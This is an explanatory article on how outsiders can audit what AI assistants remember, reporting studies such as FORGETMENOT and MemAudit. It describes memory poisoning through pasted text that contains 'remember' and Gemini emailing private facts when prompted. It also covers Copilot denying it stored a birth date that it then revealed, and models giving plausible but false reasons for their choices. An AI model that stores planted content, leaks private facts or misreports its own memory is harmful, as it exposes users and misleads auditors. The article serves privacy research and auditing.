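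Developers can handle the clearest cases with a separate filter instead of training. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes that separate software check each change before it enters the store, so that a policy that learns to rewrite memory can't also rewrite the limits on it. The paper reports no experiments, but a simple filter for passport and account numbers would be easy to build, and it would work from the first day, however well or badly the training generalises. *Fortunate Recall* likewise suggests that its readable rules could be a starting point or a constraint for a learned policy.

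## How can outsiders check what an assistant remembers?

Ruth can't see how a developer trained its model or what filter it put in front of the memory. She can check whether the memory page mentions her pregnancy, but the assistant may still have that fact even if the page doesn't show it.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary might omit something because it is less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. "Unsuitable" could easily cover a pregnancy, which is one of the facts Ruth would most want to find. ChatGPT can also list the chats, files or emails behind a personalised answer, but that list may also be incomplete.

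ChatGPT can use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off. This probably includes what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The help page doesn't describe any way for users to read these signs.

There is a case for keeping warning signs that an assistant remembers out of the user's control. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that assesses technology for families, praised Claude's editable profile as a privacy feature but pointed out that teenagers can delete what Claude remembers about them and then get less restricted answers. That is a reason to stop teenagers from deleting warning signs, but it doesn't justify hiding from everyone what kinds of signs a company keeps.

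### Facts that an assistant couldn't guess

Jarin and colleagues built FORGETMENOT, an auditing system that finds out what assistants have stored and doesn't rely on the memory page to do so. They invented two people and gave each values for 83 attributes, ranging from favourite food and blood type to bankruptcy and self-harm. They then opened free accounts for these people with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika.

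In the ordinary version of the test, each person revealed the facts over about 13 conversations while asking for help with tasks such as writing emails or planning a budget. They never asked the assistant to remember anything. Over about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, software typed the messages into each company's website and recorded the replies.

The values were rare but plausible, because a correct answer proves little if the assistant could have guessed it. If an assistant has a chance g of guessing a fact, and always answers correctly when it remembers, a correct answer multiplies the odds that it remembers by:

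1 / g

A correct answer about a person's sex only doubles the odds that the assistant remembers it, because g, the chance of guessing correctly, is about one half. Correctly giving a random nine-digit number multiplies those odds by a billion.

The researchers deleted the chats but kept the stored memory. They then looked at the memory page, asked the assistant "What do you remember about me?", and asked it about each attribute separately. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each method found.

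| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | None | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | None | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

On average, asking specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did. The gap was largest for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and there was none for Claude. Even so, Claude's page wasn't necessarily complete. The three methods together found 31.3% of the attributes, so some facts turned up with one method and not another.

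OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but in this test that question revealed less than half of what specific questions did. To ask specific questions, though, Ruth has to know what to ask about. She can ask about her pregnancy, but she probably wouldn't think to ask whether the assistant has decided that she is anxious about money. FORGETMENOT has the same limitation because it checks only for facts that the researchers supplied.

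### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted both the chats and the stored memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. They asked both direct questions about each attribute and trick questions, such as an urgent demand to complete the sentence "my blood type is...". Averaged over both kinds, the share of answers that still revealed the attribute was 2.1% for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT.

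These averages give direct and trick questions equal weight, but ChatGPT revealed the fact in about 27% of answers to direct questions and 8% of answers to trick questions. The next table covers only direct questions and compares answers before and after the researchers deleted the stored memory. In the second version of the test, the facts had arrived in pasted text. The "before" figures for Replika are back-calculated from the study's averages.

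| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before → after | Pasted text: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% → 13.4% | about 21% → 17.8% |

Deletion in Copilot removed almost everything in one version and almost nothing in the other, although it should have worked the same way in both. The test used only two invented people, so a few unusual accounts could produce a difference like this.

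Some of the answers after deletion may also have been lucky guesses. The researchers could choose a rare surname or medical condition, but attributes such as sex, marital status and country have few common values. The wording of a question can also make guessing easier, as in "Do you remember my drug rehabilitation?", which contains most of the answer.

The paper reports no control account, meaning one that had never received the facts. Such an account would show how often an assistant guesses correctly. Let L be the share of correct answers after deletion, g the share that a control account gets right, and m the share of facts that the assistant really kept. Then:

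L = m + (1 − m)g, so m = (L − g) / (1 − g)

On direct questions, ChatGPT's L is about 27.5%. ChatGPT would have kept about 19% of the facts if a control account got 10% of the questions right, and about 9% if the control account got 20% right. The researchers may already have the data for a rough check, because they could score the answers from one person's account against the other person's facts.

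Guessing is unlikely to explain everything ChatGPT revealed. After ordinary chats, it revealed an approved H-1B work visa and a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, which would be hard to guess. After text was pasted in, it mostly revealed sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household details, which would be easier to guess.

The same problem affects the figures from before deletion. An attribute apparently counted as stored if the assistant got it right even once, since ChatGPT's direct answers were correct only 35% of the time but covered 71% of the attributes. The researchers ran each test three times, and an assistant with a one-in-five chance of guessing a fact has a 49% chance of guessing it at least once in three tries. So guesses could explain part of the gap between what ChatGPT's memory page shows and what specific questions reveal. They probably don't explain much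 of Gemini's gap, because after deletion Gemini answered none of the direct questions about the ordinary chats correctly.

Low leakage can also mean an assistant tends not to guess. Claude declined to reveal the fact in over 99% of its answers to trick questions after ordinary chats and deletion. Deletion clearly had an effect, since Claude's leakage rate on direct questions fell from 10.1% to 0.6%. But the ranking of the five assistants partly reflects how readily each one makes things up.

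Finally, 48 hours may have been too short a wait. OpenAI warns that deletion may not take effect immediately, so a fact that ChatGPT revealed after two days might have been gone after 30. A second round of questions a month later would have shown whether deletion was slow or had failed.

A researcher with access to a memory system can make a stricter comparison. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) added a memory to Google's open model Gemma 3 and recorded which stored items came from each exchange. Ramesh then deleted an exchange's items and compared the result with a memory built from the same conversation without that exchange. The edited memory revealed fewer deleted answers than a model that was only told to forget. But an attacker could still tell the edited memory from the rebuilt one, possibly because the exchange had already influenced items that remained.

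### Pasted text and emails

People often paste documents into an assistant. Ruth might paste an email from her midwife that includes "remember to bring your notes" and ask for help with a reply. Jarin and colleagues tested whether assistants mistake such phrases for requests to store something. They pasted text containing an invented person's details and words like "remember", then asked for a routine task such as a summary.

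The share of attributes stored was higher from pasted text than from ordinary chats for four assistants, rising from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot, from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude, from 33.7% to 44.6% for Gemini and from 80.7% to 84.3% for ChatGPT. Replika's share appears to have fallen by about 12 points. Claude stored no names, phone numbers or other identifiers from ordinary chats, but stored half of them from pasted text.

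The word "remember" may not be the only cause, because pasted text also puts many facts into one message. In a smaller trial with 12 attributes, most assistants stored more from pasted text than when the user explicitly asked them to remember each fact. Testing the same pasted text without words like "remember" would show how much each cause contributes. Whatever the cause, outsiders can more easily plant entries in an assistant's memory if it can't distinguish a document from its user's wishes.

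The researchers also tested whether stored facts could reach other people. When they gave Gemini access to email, it disclosed the targeted fact in 31.9% of cases, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. It emailed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked in only 10% of cases. The researchers wrote prompts to draw the facts out, so these figures don't show how often Gemini discloses private facts in everyday emails. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants didn't send emails on their own.

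### How far to trust the study

The small number of invented people and the lack of a control account are bigger weaknesses than the use of a language model, GPT-4.1, to judge the answers. Two people labelled 500 responses and agreed closely with each other, and GPT-4.1 matched their final labels 99% of the time.

The products also changed while the researchers were testing them. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during the study, so the researchers excluded them. OpenAI and Anthropic redesigned their memory features that summer, and Anthropic says it added Claude's setting for sensitive topics on 25 August, after the tests had ended. In the tests, Claude stored every financial attribute, including a bank account. Anthropic now says that Claude never saves financial account numbers, but checking this would require rerunning the test.

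### Finding what is missing

Omissions are harder to audit than stored entries. An assistant may fail to mention a fact because it declined to store it, lost it in a summary, couldn't retrieve it or is withholding it. In one case, Copilot denied storing a birth date when the researchers asked directly, but revealed it in response to a trick question.

*MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) could tell some of these causes apart because it tested memory systems whose contents the researchers could read. It gave each of 50 invented users 31 hidden facts and 31 everyday tasks, each likely to bring up one of the facts without asking about it. A model then tried to reconstruct every fact, first from the whole memory and then from the five entries that the system's search returned. For facts it couldn't reconstruct, other models checked whether the user had revealed them.

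The model scored 0.61 out of 1 using Mem0's whole memory and 0.47 using the five search results. It did worst on one-off events, scoring 0.42 with the whole memory and 0.24 with the search results. On the user's preferences about how to receive help, it scored 0.77 and 0.74. To score well on an event, the model often had to link what happened to its consequences, and the systems tended to lose that link.

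Even a system that stored every word of every conversation scored only 0.62, so most of Mem0's shortfall must have come from the difficulty of inferring facts that users only hinted at, or from the model that did the reconstruction. Mem0's score therefore doesn't show that it failed to record more than a third of what mattered, and its larger problem was finding what it had stored.

The assistants completed more than 99.8% of the tasks even with no memory, so a user who is happy with the help can't tell whether the assistant remembered anything.

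This benchmark rewards a system for every fact it retains, while FORGETMENOT treats stored facts as a privacy risk. Storing both Ruth's allergy and her pregnancy would count as two successes on the first test and two risks on the second. To check how well an assistant chooses what to store, auditors would need to decide in advance which facts belong in the file, then give credit for keeping the allergy and for leaving out the pregnancy.

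### Four ways to audit

| Method | What it shows about entries | What it shows about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Files donated by users | What a product stored about real people, and often which message led to each entry | Little, unless donors also share their chats and say what they wanted remembered |
| Invented users | Which known facts a product will reveal | Which facts don't come back, but usually not why |
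| Inspection by the developer or an embedded evaluator | Everything stored, including hidden profiles, and what the system retrieves | Whether the system never wrote a fact or failed to find it |
| Logs of each decision | Which message and which rule produced an entry | Which facts the system declined, if it records them |

Of these methods, only donated files show what assistants store about real people in their everyday lives. Both Dash and colleagues and Garimella found from such files that users had asked for very few of their entries. Researchers could also ask donors whether an entry is true and whether they wanted it, which is impossible with invented users. But the method works only while exports contain the entries, and ChatGPT's apparently no longer do. Anthropic says that exports from Claude include all memory data, although Zaman and Hoque found no field for it. If the entries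 are there now, researchers could repeat the donation studies with Claude's users.

With invented users, researchers can compare several products without the companies' permission and repeat the test after each redesign, which is useful when the designs change every few months. Companies can still hinder this testing, even unintentionally. Jarin and colleagues had to leave out Grok because its bot detection blocked their software, and Mistral's assistant because free accounts could send only about 25 messages a day.

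An evaluator inside the company avoids most of these obstacles. They could read the hidden profile as well as the visible summary, run a conversation twice, once with a message removed, and see which entries the search returned. The company would still decide what the evaluator could examine and publish, and reading real users' files would invade their privacy. To avoid this, the evaluator could create invented users inside the company's system. They would then know the facts about each user and see the full memory without opening Ruth's file.

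Logs are the best way to learn why an entry exists. The exports that Dash and colleagues studied linked each ChatGPT memory entry to a message but didn't include the reason ChatGPT saved it. A better log would record the message, the rule that applied and the model version. If the model generates the reason itself, an auditor shouldn't assume it is true, because a model can give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its choice. The auditor could change the detail the model cited and check whether the model still writes the entry.

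Only a log can show directly that an assistant considered a fact and left it out. The log could omit the fact itself and record only "declined one health fact, sensitive topics off", which would still let Ruth or an auditor confirm that the rule worked. Existing logs are much more limited. Anthropic records when an owner of an organisation on its Enterprise plan switches memory on or off, but not when a member edits an entry. That keeps Ruth's corrections away from her employer, but an auditor couldn't use this log to count how often people correct Claude's memory.

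### What developers publish

OpenAI tested its rebuilt memory against earlier versions on the three goals described in the previous section. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores:

| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

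The new system made substantial gains but still failed about a quarter of the tests of accuracy over time, and none of the scores measures restraint.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, seem a natural place for the missing results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers subjects such as mental health, emotional reliance, false claims and bias, but its table of contents has no entry for memory. The card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of how the model handles conversations about self-harm and violence when it has the "safety context" from other conversations. Those tests measure the model's replies, so they can't show whether the safeguard keeps the right information. Anthropic says on its help page that it evaluates memory to help keep users safe, but the page gives no results.

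OpenAI could adapt one of its bias tests to check the effects of memory. The GPT-5.5 Instant card describes a test that gives the model the same request from users whose names are more common among men or among women, then scores any harmful differences between the answers. The test uses more than 600 prompts. OpenAI could similarly ask for hotel suggestions with and without "anxious about money" in the assistant's memory, and publish how often such entries made the answer worse.
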